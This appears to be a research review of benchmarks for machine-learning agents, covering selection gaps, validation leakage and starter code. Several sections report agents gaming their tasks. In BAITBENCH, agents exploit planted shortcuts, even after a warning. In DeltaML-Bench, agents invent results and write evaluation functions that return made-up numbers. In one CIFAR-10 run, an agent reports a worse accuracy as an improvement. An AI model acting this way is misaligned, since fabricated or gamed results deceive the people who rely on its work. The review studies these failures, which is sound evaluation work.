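In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested AIDE and three agents of their own on MLE-bench Lite. They ran the agents in AIRA-dojo, Meta's framework for such agents, with DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model. AIDE's medal rate kept rising for 24 hours when judged by its own validation scores, but its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

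When the researchers used hidden-test scores to choose each agent's final script from the scripts it had already written, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. They then let the agents use these scores throughout the search as well.

| Agent | Gain from using hidden-test scores throughout, in points |
|---|---|
| AIRA with Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 |
| AIRA with evolutionary search | 12.4 |
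| AIRA, always improving the best script | 15.0 |
| AIDE, always improving the best script | 16.6 |

For the first two agents, which also spend time on scripts that do not have the best score, a better final choice was enough to get the whole gain. The other two agents always build on the script with the best score so far. If that score comes from luck or a bug, they can spend hours improving the wrong script. A better final choice recovered more than 60% of the gain for them, but could not recover the lost time.

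Such figures overstate what an agent could gain from better selection, because hidden-test scores partly reflect luck. Suppose that a hundred scripts all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and that the hidden test has 1,600 rows. If each script's luck is independent, the highest hidden-test score will be about 82.5%. Someone who used these scores to pick the top script would appear to gain about 2.5 points, even though the scripts are equally good.

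### Validation scores that are wrong

The fall in AIDE's actual medal rate needs another explanation, such as the bugs in the invented example. Nam and colleagues report a real case of a misleading validation score. When they ran MLE-STAR on the Spaceship Titanic competition without its check for train-test leakage, its attempt to improve a script had opposite effects on the validation and test scores.

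| Spaceship Titanic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Test accuracy | 0.803 | 0.734 |

The agent had built features from the column it was supposed to predict, which records whether each passenger vanished. One such feature might be the share of a passenger's cabin-mates who vanished. The validation rows include that column, so the feature reveals part of the answer. The test rows do not, so the model loses information it relies on.

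A larger validation set would not have reduced this error, as it would an error due to chance. This is a single case with a safeguard switched off, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 to prevent errors of this kind. Its harness splits the labelled data once, before the search starts. The agent trains models on 80% of the rows. The harness scores every script on another 10% and shows the agent the score but not the labels. It uses the last 10% to choose the final script. In a comparison version, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as AIDE does. Both versions used Gemini 3 Pro.

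| Version of AIRA2 | Percentile rank, 24 h | Percentile rank, 72 h | Any-medal rate, 24 h | Any-medal rate, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

With fixed validation data, the agent kept improving for three days, but when agents scored themselves, they barely improved after the first day. Fixing the validation data gave better results even though it left the agent with a fifth less training data. In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the benefit at 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the table implies.

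The team then tested whether the agent was fitting its scripts to the rows that guided the search. If it were, the untouched 10% would be a much better basis for choosing the final script than those rows. The difference was marginal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from unreliable scoring rather than memorising the validation data, though they expect that true overfitting could become a problem with more computing power.

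Fixed scoring could help for at least two reasons. If each script makes its own random split, some scripts may get easier rows than others, whereas a shared split gives them all the same rows. Scoring by the harness also prevents some bugs from producing a false score. In one of the team's runs, a bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ruined all further progress. The experiment changed the split, the access to labels and the scoring together, so we can't tell which mattered most. None of these changes requires the hidden-test labels, and a company could make the same changes on a new dataset.

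### One session or many attempts

Validation can also be consistent without a fixed harness. Brilliantov and colleagues compared repeated independent attempts with Malena, which works in one long session. The selection gap was 6.8 percentile points for the independent attempts and 1.9 for Malena.

Malena may benefit from using the same validation code throughout. Independent attempts may each choose a different validation method. On the taxi data, one might hold out random rides and report an error of $3.80, while another holds out the most recent month and reports $4.10. The second script may well be better, because predicting a later month is harder, but a harness that compares only the two numbers will choose the first.

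The table collects the gaps from these studies. The rows use different tasks, backbones and measures, so only broad comparisons make sense.

| Agent | Tasks | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE and the AIRA-dojo agents | 22 | 9 to 13 points of medal rate |
| AIRA2 with fixed validation data | 30 | about 4 percentile points |
| Independent attempts | 29 | 6.8 percentile points |
| Malena, one session | 29 | 1.9 percentile points |
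| Malena, three sessions at once | 14 | 4.0 percentile points |
| Malena, three sessions that exchange messages | 14 | 9.7 percentile points |

The last row helps explain why, in the harness comparison, Malena's medal rate fell by 22.4 points when three sessions ran at once and could exchange messages. If someone had chosen each final script using the hidden labels, the rate would have fallen by only 7.4 points, from 60.4% to 53.0%. So about two-thirds of the loss came from poor selection, and the rest from a lack of good scripts.

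### Why reusing validation data may do little harm

AIRA2's results suggest that an agent can use one sound validation set many times without much harm. Human researchers have likewise reused some public benchmarks for years, and tests on fresh data have mostly confirmed the improvements. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that this is because successful strategies are short. A researcher may run hundreds of experiments, but the winning recipe is often a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. A recipe that short has little room for details that suit only the validation rows.

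There is a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only through a message, which must come from a list of $M$ possible messages fixed in advance. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the gap between the validation error and the true error is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every message on the list, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of validation rows. The list can be very long without making the limit much larger, because $M$ appears inside a logarithm.

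Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. One agent, Claude Opus in Claude Code, developed a model using validation scores. A second condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third rebuilt the model from only that prompt and the training data. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. In one case, the first agent had made about 30 unusual choices in training a small language model, and 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance. With eight tokens, performance fell sharply.

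In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. This worked as well as showing it the full score, or better, and it makes it possible to calculate a limit on overfitting. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation rows, the first model's true accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of its validation score, and the seventh's is within 4.7 points. These limits hold for all seven models at once with 95% confidence. The first submission always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways, but this only roughly doubles the limit.

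The researchers also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when another agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that repeated use of a validation set need not do much harm, but the conditions were favourable. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and many Kaggle tasks allow far fewer. With 200 rows, the same formula gives limits of about 12 points for the first model and more than 23 for the seventh. Several of the datasets are also famous, so a few words may have been enough for the third agent to recall a recipe it already knew. The harness also kept the validation data fixed and did the scoring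 itself, as AIRA2's does. On MLE-bench, many agents make their own validation split and write their own scoring code. The theory does not cover cases where the validation score itself is wrong, as it was on Spaceship Titanic.

### Faulty tasks and leaked labels

The hidden test can be wrong too. MLE-bench's maintainers list known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions, including the three with crowded leaderboards. In four others, the files given to the agent reveal test labels or information that makes it easy to get a near-perfect score.

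| Competition | Known fault |
|---|---|
| Recognising gestures | Test files contain the labels |
| Locating smartphones | Log files make a perfect score trivial |
| Outlining structures in kidney images | Extra files make a nearly perfect score trivial |
| Random Acts of Pizza | One column reveals who received a pizza |

The remaining four have problems such as missing data. In a speech-recognition task, for example, the same speakers can appear in the training and test data, so a model may score well by learning their voices. The maintainers have postponed repairs until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing results. They recommend dropping the pizza competition.

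A fault in a competition inflates an agent's score only if the agent uses it. In the experiments that trained a model on one competition at a time, the best average score on the pizza task was 0.663, where 1 is perfect, so the agents evidently made little use of the column that reveals the answers. A more thorough agent might notice the column and get a perfect score. Two agents' medal rates could then differ because one of them found the leak.

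The four leaks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to the medal rate on the full benchmark. In early 2026, the top two leaderboard entries, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), were the only ones marked "known leakage". Disarray led the best unmarked entry (61.3%) by more than 16 points, so the four leaks alone cannot explain its lead. Disarray combined four frontier models, which may also have helped.

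The March 2026 complaint on the project's GitHub page describes a more powerful kind of leakage. It reports that LoongFlow used hidden-test scores to decide which scripts to develop. It also reports that Disarray's developers had disclosed using test-set feedback, but that outsiders could not check how it worked. An agent with such feedback can avoid the selection gap on every task, including tasks without faults.

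The same complaint quotes the developers of the Kapso agent, who end a run as soon as the grader reports a medal. This uses much less information, but it can still stop the agent from replacing a medal-winning script with a worse one. In their comparison with Pro² Agent, Chen and colleagues exclude submissions that used test-set feedback but include Kapso's medal rate of 50.7%.

### How often agents take a shortcut

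Leaks like these would matter less if agents usually ignored them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts by planting them in three artificial tasks with tabular data. The agent can repeatedly check its score on a public test set, and the researchers then score it on a second, hidden test set. Each shortcut raises the public score but fails on the hidden set.

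In the first task, many rows come from the same source, such as one customer or device. The public test contains the same sources as the training data, so a script can use each source's earlier values to predict the test rows. The second test set contains only new sources, so this lookup fails. This task resembles the speech-recognition task with repeated speakers. In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random, so no legitimate method can do better than 50%.

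Two LLM judges reviewed runs from seven agents and concluded that 57.1% of the runs had taken the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. Among the agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's figure is misleadingly low because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

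Prasad and colleagues call this behaviour cheating, which is debatable for half of the runs. In those, the agent's instructions were to maximise the public score, with no mention of validity. A Kaggle contestant who noticed repeated customers might well use them too. In the other half, the instructions included a warning against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut slightly more often with the warning.

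The rates do not apply directly to MLE-bench, where an agent normally gets no test score during its run. The tasks were also designed to tempt the agents, and newer models may behave differently. But an agent does see its score on its own validation data, which can share sources with its training data or contain near-copies of it.

Another LLM judge read the runs in which both judges had found a shortcut. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of these runs included notes in which the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method. Developers could therefore catch many of these cases by reading the logs, without a second test set, but they could not find them from a medal table.

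## What starter code does for the agent

An agent on MLE-bench has to get a first script working before it can win a medal. A weak model can spend a long time on that, as the untrained model in the AceGRPO experiments did. Many other tests give the agent starter code, a working script or repository to improve.

For the taxi-fare task, a starter script might read the table of rides, hold out 2,000 of them as validation data, train a small model, compute its root-mean-square error and save predictions in the format the grader accepts. An agent could run it unchanged and have a valid submission within minutes. If a later change broke the script, the agent could go back to the original.

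### One task from MLAgentBench

MLAgentBench, a Stanford University benchmark, works this way. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* with 15 tasks, most of which include a training script. One task is to improve a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The agent has to beat the script's accuracy by more than 10%, using at most ten epochs (passes through the training data).

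| Part of the work | What the script supplies | What the agent can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the data | Code that reads and rescales the images | Whether to add altered copies, such as mirror images |
| Split | Separate training and test images | Whether to hold out validation data |
| Metric | A function that computes accuracy | Nothing |
| Model | A network with two convolution layers and three ordinary ones | The number and size of the layers, or a different network |
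| Training | A learning rate of 0.1, batches of 128 images, five epochs | All of these settings, up to ten epochs |
| Submission | Code that saves a probability for each class | Nothing |

In an example run, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude-1 model ran the script unchanged and got an accuracy of 52.5%. It then tripled the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. It went back to the original script and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and got 49.3%. Finally, it increased the number of filters in the convolution layers from 6 and 16 to 32 and 64, and accuracy rose to 64.3%.

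The agent's result is 22% above the starting score, so the run was a success, although good image networks had passed 90% on CIFAR-10 years earlier. The agent ran real experiments, but they only adjusted a network someone else had chosen. The script also prints the test accuracy after every epoch, so the agent compared its versions on the same test images used to score its final result.

Even with a script, an agent can misunderstand the task. In a competition on Parkinson's disease, one agent tried to raise an error measure that should be minimized, because the task description did not specify which direction was better. In another CIFAR-10 run, the agent reported an accuracy of 26.35% as an improvement over a baseline of 51.80%.

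Some tasks remain hard even with starter code. The GPT-4 agent was given working code for both of the following tasks. It succeeded in almost 90% of runs on a task about classifying research papers, but never on BabyLM, which involves training a language model on a small amount of text. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average on a later version of the benchmark with 13 tasks.

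In four of the original tasks, the supplied code does not run by itself, so Huang and colleagues compare the agent with random guessing instead. One of these tasks is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing is 50% accurate, so anything above 55% counts as a success. That threshold mostly tests whether the agent can get a model to work at all.

### What different tests supply

Some tests use published research code as the starting point. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), agents try to improve on the results of 48 research repositories. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks from machine-learning papers and provides no baseline code. The table compares these with other tests, including METR's RE-Bench.

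| Test | What the agent starts with | What its score is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Description, data and a sample submission | Human leaderboard |
| AIRS-Bench | Description and data | A minimum baseline and the best published result |
| MLAgentBench | The same, plus a simple script for most tasks | The script's own score |
| ML-Agent's tests | An MLE-bench competition, plus a simple script | The script's own score |
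| RE-Bench | A working solution | That solution and a strong reference solution |
| DeltaML-Bench | A paper, its repository and its data | The result in the paper |

The tests of ML-Agent, the small model trained on nine tasks, are the easiest to misread. Liu and colleagues took ten of the test tasks from MLE-bench but ran them in the MLAgentBench environment, which needs an initial script. MLE-bench doesn't provide one, so they had GPT-4o-mini write a simple, bug-free script for each competition. They also kept the 15-step and 30-minute limits they had used when collecting data.

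The results therefore give little indication of how many medals ML-Agent, or the agents it was compared with, would win in a standard MLE-bench run. AIDE with GPT-5 had the same time limit as ML-Agent, so AIDE's gains do not show what it could do in 24 hours.

Starter code may also hide the benefit of searching for models. MLE-STAR begins by searching the web for suitable models, but a starter script already contains a working one. An agent can replace that model, but adjusting it may be safer if the score depends on improvement within half an hour.

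### Measuring improvement over a script

Liu and colleagues measure an agent's gain on a task as

$$\Delta = \beta\,\frac{\bar{m} - m_{\text{init}}}{m_{\text{init}}}$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the agent's average score over eight runs and $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the starting script. The factor $\beta$ is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better, so a positive gain is always an improvement.

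An agent can more easily achieve a large percentage improvement over a weak starter script. For example, an agent might end up with the same taxi-fare model whichever script it starts from, with an error of five dollars, while the best human's model has an error of three dollars.

| Error of the starting script | Error of the final script | Gain over the starting script | Share of the gap to the best human closed |
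|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $5 | 58% | 78% |
| $9 | $5 | 44% | 67% |
| $6 | $5 | 17% | 33% |

The final model is equally useful in all three cases. The last column resembles RE-Bench's scale, on which the starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. This scale makes tasks with different metrics easier to compare, but its scores still depend on the starting script. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), which uses AIRS-Bench, describes a scale on which a minimum baseline scores 0 and the best published result scores 1, whatever code the agent starts with.

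The percentage gain also depends on how the metric is expressed. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the gain is 5.6%, but the same change cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, a 50% gain. If the starter script already scores 0.98 on a metric with a maximum of 1, the agent can gain only about 2%. An error can fall by at most 100% but rise without limit, so one bad task can dominate an average.

The ML-Agent results show both effects. Its gains on the 13 tasks add up to 213%, and three tasks account for 75% of this: recognising whales in photographs (72.9%), cleaning up scanned documents (52.4%) and CIFAR-10 (33.8%). On a separate competition about recordings of whale calls, the gain was only 0.7%. The table compares the mean and median over the 13 tasks.

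| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Agent | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| AIDE with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 8.8% |
| AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| AIDE with DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 1.4% |

ML-Agent is well ahead of AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mean but slightly behind on the median, mainly because of one task, identifying leaf species, on which AIDE with Gemini had an average gain of −84%. On the other twelve tasks, AIDE with Gemini had a mean gain of 19.3%. ML-Agent leads DeepSeek-R1 on both measures.

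The document-cleaning task shows that a large gain can come mostly from training the supplied network better. GPT-4o-mini's script trains a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, for only five epochs. In one run, ML-Agent changed the learning rate, doubled the number of epochs and switched the optimiser, which brought the error down to 0.084. It then tried a learning rate ten times smaller, which raised the error to 0.262, and reversed the change. These were sensible steps, but the error was still far above the prompt's target of 0.01.

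Liu and colleagues could have reported the test results on the same scale as their training reward, as a share of the gap to the best human score. A weak starter script would still have helped, but gains would have been easier to compare across tasks.

A fixed threshold for success can exclude every run that followed the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave the agents a working script with an AUC of 0.7148. Of 312 runs, ten broke the rules on using data, for example by training on labelled flights meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. The best run that followed the rules reached 0.7695, a gain of 7.7%. MLAgentBench's 10% rule would set the threshold at 0.7863, which only runs that broke the rules reached.

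### Improving published research code

A published research repository is usually a stronger starting point than a script by GPT-4o-mini. Moukpe and colleagues began with about 380 papers published after January 2024. Workers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository, checking whether they could install the code, find the data and start training on a single GPU. The 48 repositories that passed cover tasks including image classification, forecasting and predicting the properties of molecules.

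The researchers tested two models from 2025 in two harnesses. Modular is a fairly plain harness adapted from METR's work. ARG, the team's own harness, explores a tree of solutions. Each agent had 24 hours per task, split into four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs. A run succeeded if it beat the paper's result by any amount. The table also shows the share of runs that the researchers' checks flagged for gaming the task, for example by inventing a result.

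| Model and harness | Success, 6-hour runs | Success, 12-hour runs | Gaming, 6-hour runs | Gaming, 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 clearly did better with ARG, while Claude's success rate hardly depended on the harness. GPT-5's individual attempts with ARG were more reliable when they ran longer, but two longer attempts together succeeded on slightly fewer tasks (27 of 48) than four shorter ones (30 of 48).

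The gains are spread even more unevenly across tasks than ML-Agent's. With ARG and six-hour runs, GPT-5 improved on the published results by 10.3% on average, counting any result below the baseline as zero. But across the eight combinations of model, harness and run length, the top five tasks accounted for 58.0% to 97.8% of the total gain. In six of the eight, the median task had no gain.

Some baselines may be easier to beat than others. No agent succeeded on any of the three tasks that use CIFAR images, while on ClinTox, a dataset on drug toxicity, at least half the runs succeeded in every combination. Moukpe and colleagues compare each agent with the number printed in the paper, whereas *MLAgentBench* takes its baseline from running the supplied script unchanged. If a repository's code scores above the paper's figure on a fresh run, an agent can succeed without improving anything. An agent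 can also improve the code and still fail, because a repository could qualify with a training time of up to 24 hours and no agent had more than 12 hours per run.

The scoring method also makes gaming easier, because the scoring script runs an evaluation function from the agent's solution. An agent can write a function that returns an invented number. MLE-bench's grader instead computes the score from the agent's predictions. *FML-bench* (2025), another benchmark that supplies code, gives agents a list of files they must not change.

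Moukpe and colleagues check for invented results, missing model files and implausible training logs, and have a language model review the record of each run. They do not know how often these checks are wrong. Words such as "dummy" or "fake" in the code can trigger a warning, so some flagged runs may not have involved gaming. They found no gaming with ARG, but did not test which part of the harness might explain this.

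### Reasons to supply starter code

Starter code lets researchers test one skill at a time. If an agent fails on MLE-bench because it saves its predictions in the wrong format, its score doesn't show whether it can improve a model. Huang and colleagues supplied scripts partly to make sure agents could submit properly. When two agents start from the same code, a difference in their scores is also more likely to come from the changes they made.

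Experiments can also take much less time. In the flight-delay task, each experiment had a limit of two minutes, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could test each pairing of harness and model dozens of times. For a small model like ML-Agent's, a working script also makes early attempts more likely to produce a score it can learn from.

Much real work also starts from existing code. A taxi company, for example, probably already has a fare model and wants a better one. But its engineers may have spent years on that model, so improving it would be harder than improving a script that GPT-4o-mini wrote for a test. DeltaML-Bench is closer to this situation because its agents have to understand unfamiliar code and beat a published result.

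An existing project can also contain mistakes that do not show up in the score. In the flight-delay data, the departure time is the time the plane actually left, although the task description calls it the scheduled time. A forecast made before departure could not use the actual time. This mistake does not affect comparisons between agents, since they all had the same data, but an agent could keep raising its score without noticing that its model would be useless for real forecasts.

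Gains over a starting script may also shrink on new data. The agents tuned their scripts on flights from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested them on flights from 2007, only a third of the gain remained.

### Testing the same agent without the script

The simplest way to measure the value of starter code would be to give one agent the same task with and without it, but no such experiment seems to have been published. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) evaluates agents on MLGym, a set of 13 tasks with supplied baselines, and counts a run as successful if it beats the baseline. *DiscoBench* lists freedom from bias towards the starting code as one of four criteria for a good benchmark. It rates MLGym as failing this criterion and MLE-bench as partly meeting it, but it also rates itself as meeting all four, and these ratings do not measure how much the code helps.

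*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents improved a program for training language models without any records of earlier attempts. They still had the best code so far, because the system needs something to edit. The experiment therefore tests the value of the history but not of the code.

Other benchmarks leave out part of the code. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives agents incomplete starter code, and *ResearchGym* keeps a paper's baselines but removes its new method. Researchers would have to run the same agents with the complete code to measure how much the missing part would help.

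Strong agents can manage without starter code on some tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, and on a code-generation task all three runs beat the best published result, with an average score of 0.231 against 0.187. All four runs also beat the best published result on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to (90.9% against 85.4% accuracy). But on a similar pronoun test the agent got a perfect score, which the researchers say usually results from an unfair solution. Starter code probably matters less to an agent like AIRA2 than to a 7-billion-parameter model, but we can't tell from these results how much less.

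A good experiment would use three versions of each task. In the first, the agent would get only the description and data, as on MLE-bench. In the second, it would also get a script that loads the data and submits the same prediction for every row. In the third, the script would include a working model. Researchers would compare final hidden-test scores rather than gains over the script, because the first version has no script.

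The difference between the first two versions would show how much the agent loses by having to set up the task itself. The difference between the second and third would show the value of a ready-made model, which could be negative because an agent might spend its whole run adjusting a weak network when it would have chosen a better one by itself. Liu and colleagues have already prepared scripts for at least 15 MLE-bench competitions, so the experiment would need little new material.

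## From competition scores to open-ended work

A test can supply starter code that a real project may lack. A past competition also comes with a problem, a dataset and a metric, and often a public winning solution. In open-ended work, the agent has to choose the problem, data, metric or method itself, and there is no known solution to recover. For example, a taxi company might ask for better fare estimates. If an estimate is two dollars too low, the company loses money on the ride, and if it is two dollars too high, the customer may go elsewhere. Root-mean-square error penalises both mistakes equally, so the company may need a different metric, and the agent would have to notice this itself.

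The argument that medal rates overstate ability at such work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A past competition supplies the problem, the data, the metric and often a recoverable answer.
2. Open-ended work lacks at least one of these.
3. What the competition supplies accounts for much of the agents' success.
4. A competition score therefore overstates how well an agent would do on open-ended work.

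The first premise fits MLE-bench well, although solution leakage varies between agents. The second is true by definition, but some tasks are less open-ended than others. The taxi company, for example, already has its data and perhaps a working model. The third premise is more doubtful. To test it, researchers have to remove one kind of help and measure how far the results fall.

A comparison between competitions and open-ended research would also have to use the same standard of success for both, which is difficult. A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% to 40% of entrants, depending on the competition, while several tests of research ability compare agents with the best published result. If an agent succeeds on 70% of competitions and 20% of research tasks, part of the drop comes from the higher standard.

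### Competitions without a standard method

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions held at research conferences from 2022 to 2024. One task is to merge several language models into one, and another is to make an image model forget some of its training data. The benchmark excludes problems that a standard method such as boosted trees would solve. The agent is still given the problem, the metric and starter code with a simple baseline. It tunes its method on development data, and the version that scores best there is run on a hidden test. The final score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the top human that the agent closes, similar to RE-Bench's scale.

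The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap, even though Zhang and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts at each task. Two-thirds of that average came from one task, predicting rainfall from satellite data. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged only 3.7%. These models are now two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

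In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) assembled 20 competitions in medical imaging, where datasets are large and need specialised preparation. They ran GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models in AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, all agents that had won medals on MLE-bench. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human entrants.

This is a problem for the third premise as it stands. The medical competitions also supplied a problem, data and a metric, and the agents still failed, so these are not enough for success. Kenia and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in both specialist knowledge and engineering. A medal rate on MLE-bench may therefore be a poor guide even to other competitions. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

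### Published results as the standard

*NatureBench* (2026), the benchmark on which Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert were tested outside Kaggle, has 90 tasks based on studies in Nature-family journals. Its developers started with about 5,500 papers from 2022 to 2025. They kept a paper only if its main contribution was a machine-learning task with public data and a metric that a program could compute. After further checks, they removed another 45 tasks for systematic defects. The remaining tasks cover subjects such as single-cell biology, proteins and molecule design. Because of this selection, the tasks resemble competitions more than most scientific work does.

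The agent has four hours and at most one GPU, and it cannot search the web. Its result on each dataset is the relative gap between its score and the published one, calculated in the same way as ML-Agent's gain over a starter script. If the published error is 10 and the agent's is 8, the gap is 0.2. A task's result is the average over its datasets.

In June 2026, the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. The 17.8% figure understates the agent's ability, because a published score near the metric's maximum leaves little room for improvement, just as a strong starter script does. Opus 4.7's median gap from the published result was −0.007, or less than 1%.

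The standard is also closer to a gold medal than to a bronze, and MARS+ won gold in about a third of its MLE-bench runs. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but the figures do not show a sharp drop in agents' performance outside Kaggle.

Unlike MLE-bench, the test gives agents an advantage by letting them submit as often as they like and see their scores on the hidden test data. An LLM judge reads each run afterwards and rejects invented outputs and attempts to exploit this feedback. It rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 90 submissions and none from Opus 4.7. The judge could easily miss milder overfitting, in which an agent keeps changes that raise its test score by chance.

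The developers also examined how ten of the agents worked across 900 runs. In 45.5% of the valid successes, the agent had turned the scientific problem into a familiar prediction task. They attributed 45.1% of the failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to too little computing time. Misunderstanding the task was rarely the main cause. The skills agents practise on Kaggle therefore seem useful in science when a problem can be treated as a familiar prediction task, and much less useful when it needs a method designed around the subject.

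### Methods that must work in several settings

A Kaggle script has to work on one dataset, but a researcher who invents an optimiser wants it to work on many. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* around this difference. The agent may change only one component of a research program, as in the Lite version on which MLExpert was tested. Tasks that involve the model's design also limit the model's size. The agent can read complete code for at least three strong existing methods, and the researchers score its own method in at least three settings.

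On each metric, the worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The researchers combine the scores for the $K$ settings with a geometric mean:

$$S_{\text{task}} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k\Big)^{1/K}$$

A geometric mean makes it hard for high scores to compensate for a failure. A method that scores 60, 60 and 5 has an ordinary average of 42 but a geometric mean of 26.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 36.0, but the best existing methods averaged 42.6. It had three chances to test its ideas, and its first attempts averaged 28.1. It did better than the existing methods in robotics and in optimisation and theory, but much worse on tasks in privacy, security and robustness (27.6 against 45.6).

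The human baseline in this comparison consists of finished, published methods, some refined over years, so it does not show what a researcher could do with three tests. Agents also start with these methods. An agent that submitted the best one unchanged would presumably score about as well as the baseline, so in trying to improve their programs, many agents made them worse. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the supplied methods and few introduced new mechanisms.

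Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for a new method with one that asked for ordinary tuning. The results hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other models did better when asked to tune. Because a competition score credits tuning as much as invention, it would overstate the ability of the weaker models more than that of the stronger ones.

### Improving a language model without supplied data

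Unlike the tests above, which supply the agent's data, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own training data. The agent gets a small language model that has been trained on general text but not to follow instructions, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has no starter code and can use any training method. The test uses four such models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

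In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, filtered out any that resembled HumanEval problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit its time limit after nearly six hours, less than 40% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed a missing file, and the model solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, from zero at the start. Most of the important decisions in this run were about which data to use and how much, which Kaggle tasks with fixed datasets don't test in the same way.

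The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies' own instruction-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain came from following the required answer format. The original models scored 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few worked examples, without any training. About a quarter of the gain came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

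Agents did win on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Gemma model to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. This does not show that the agent is the better engineer, because Google was training a general assistant and the agent was training for one test. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad competence in this kind of training. The score covers 28 separate jobs, but each trained model only has to do well on one benchmark.

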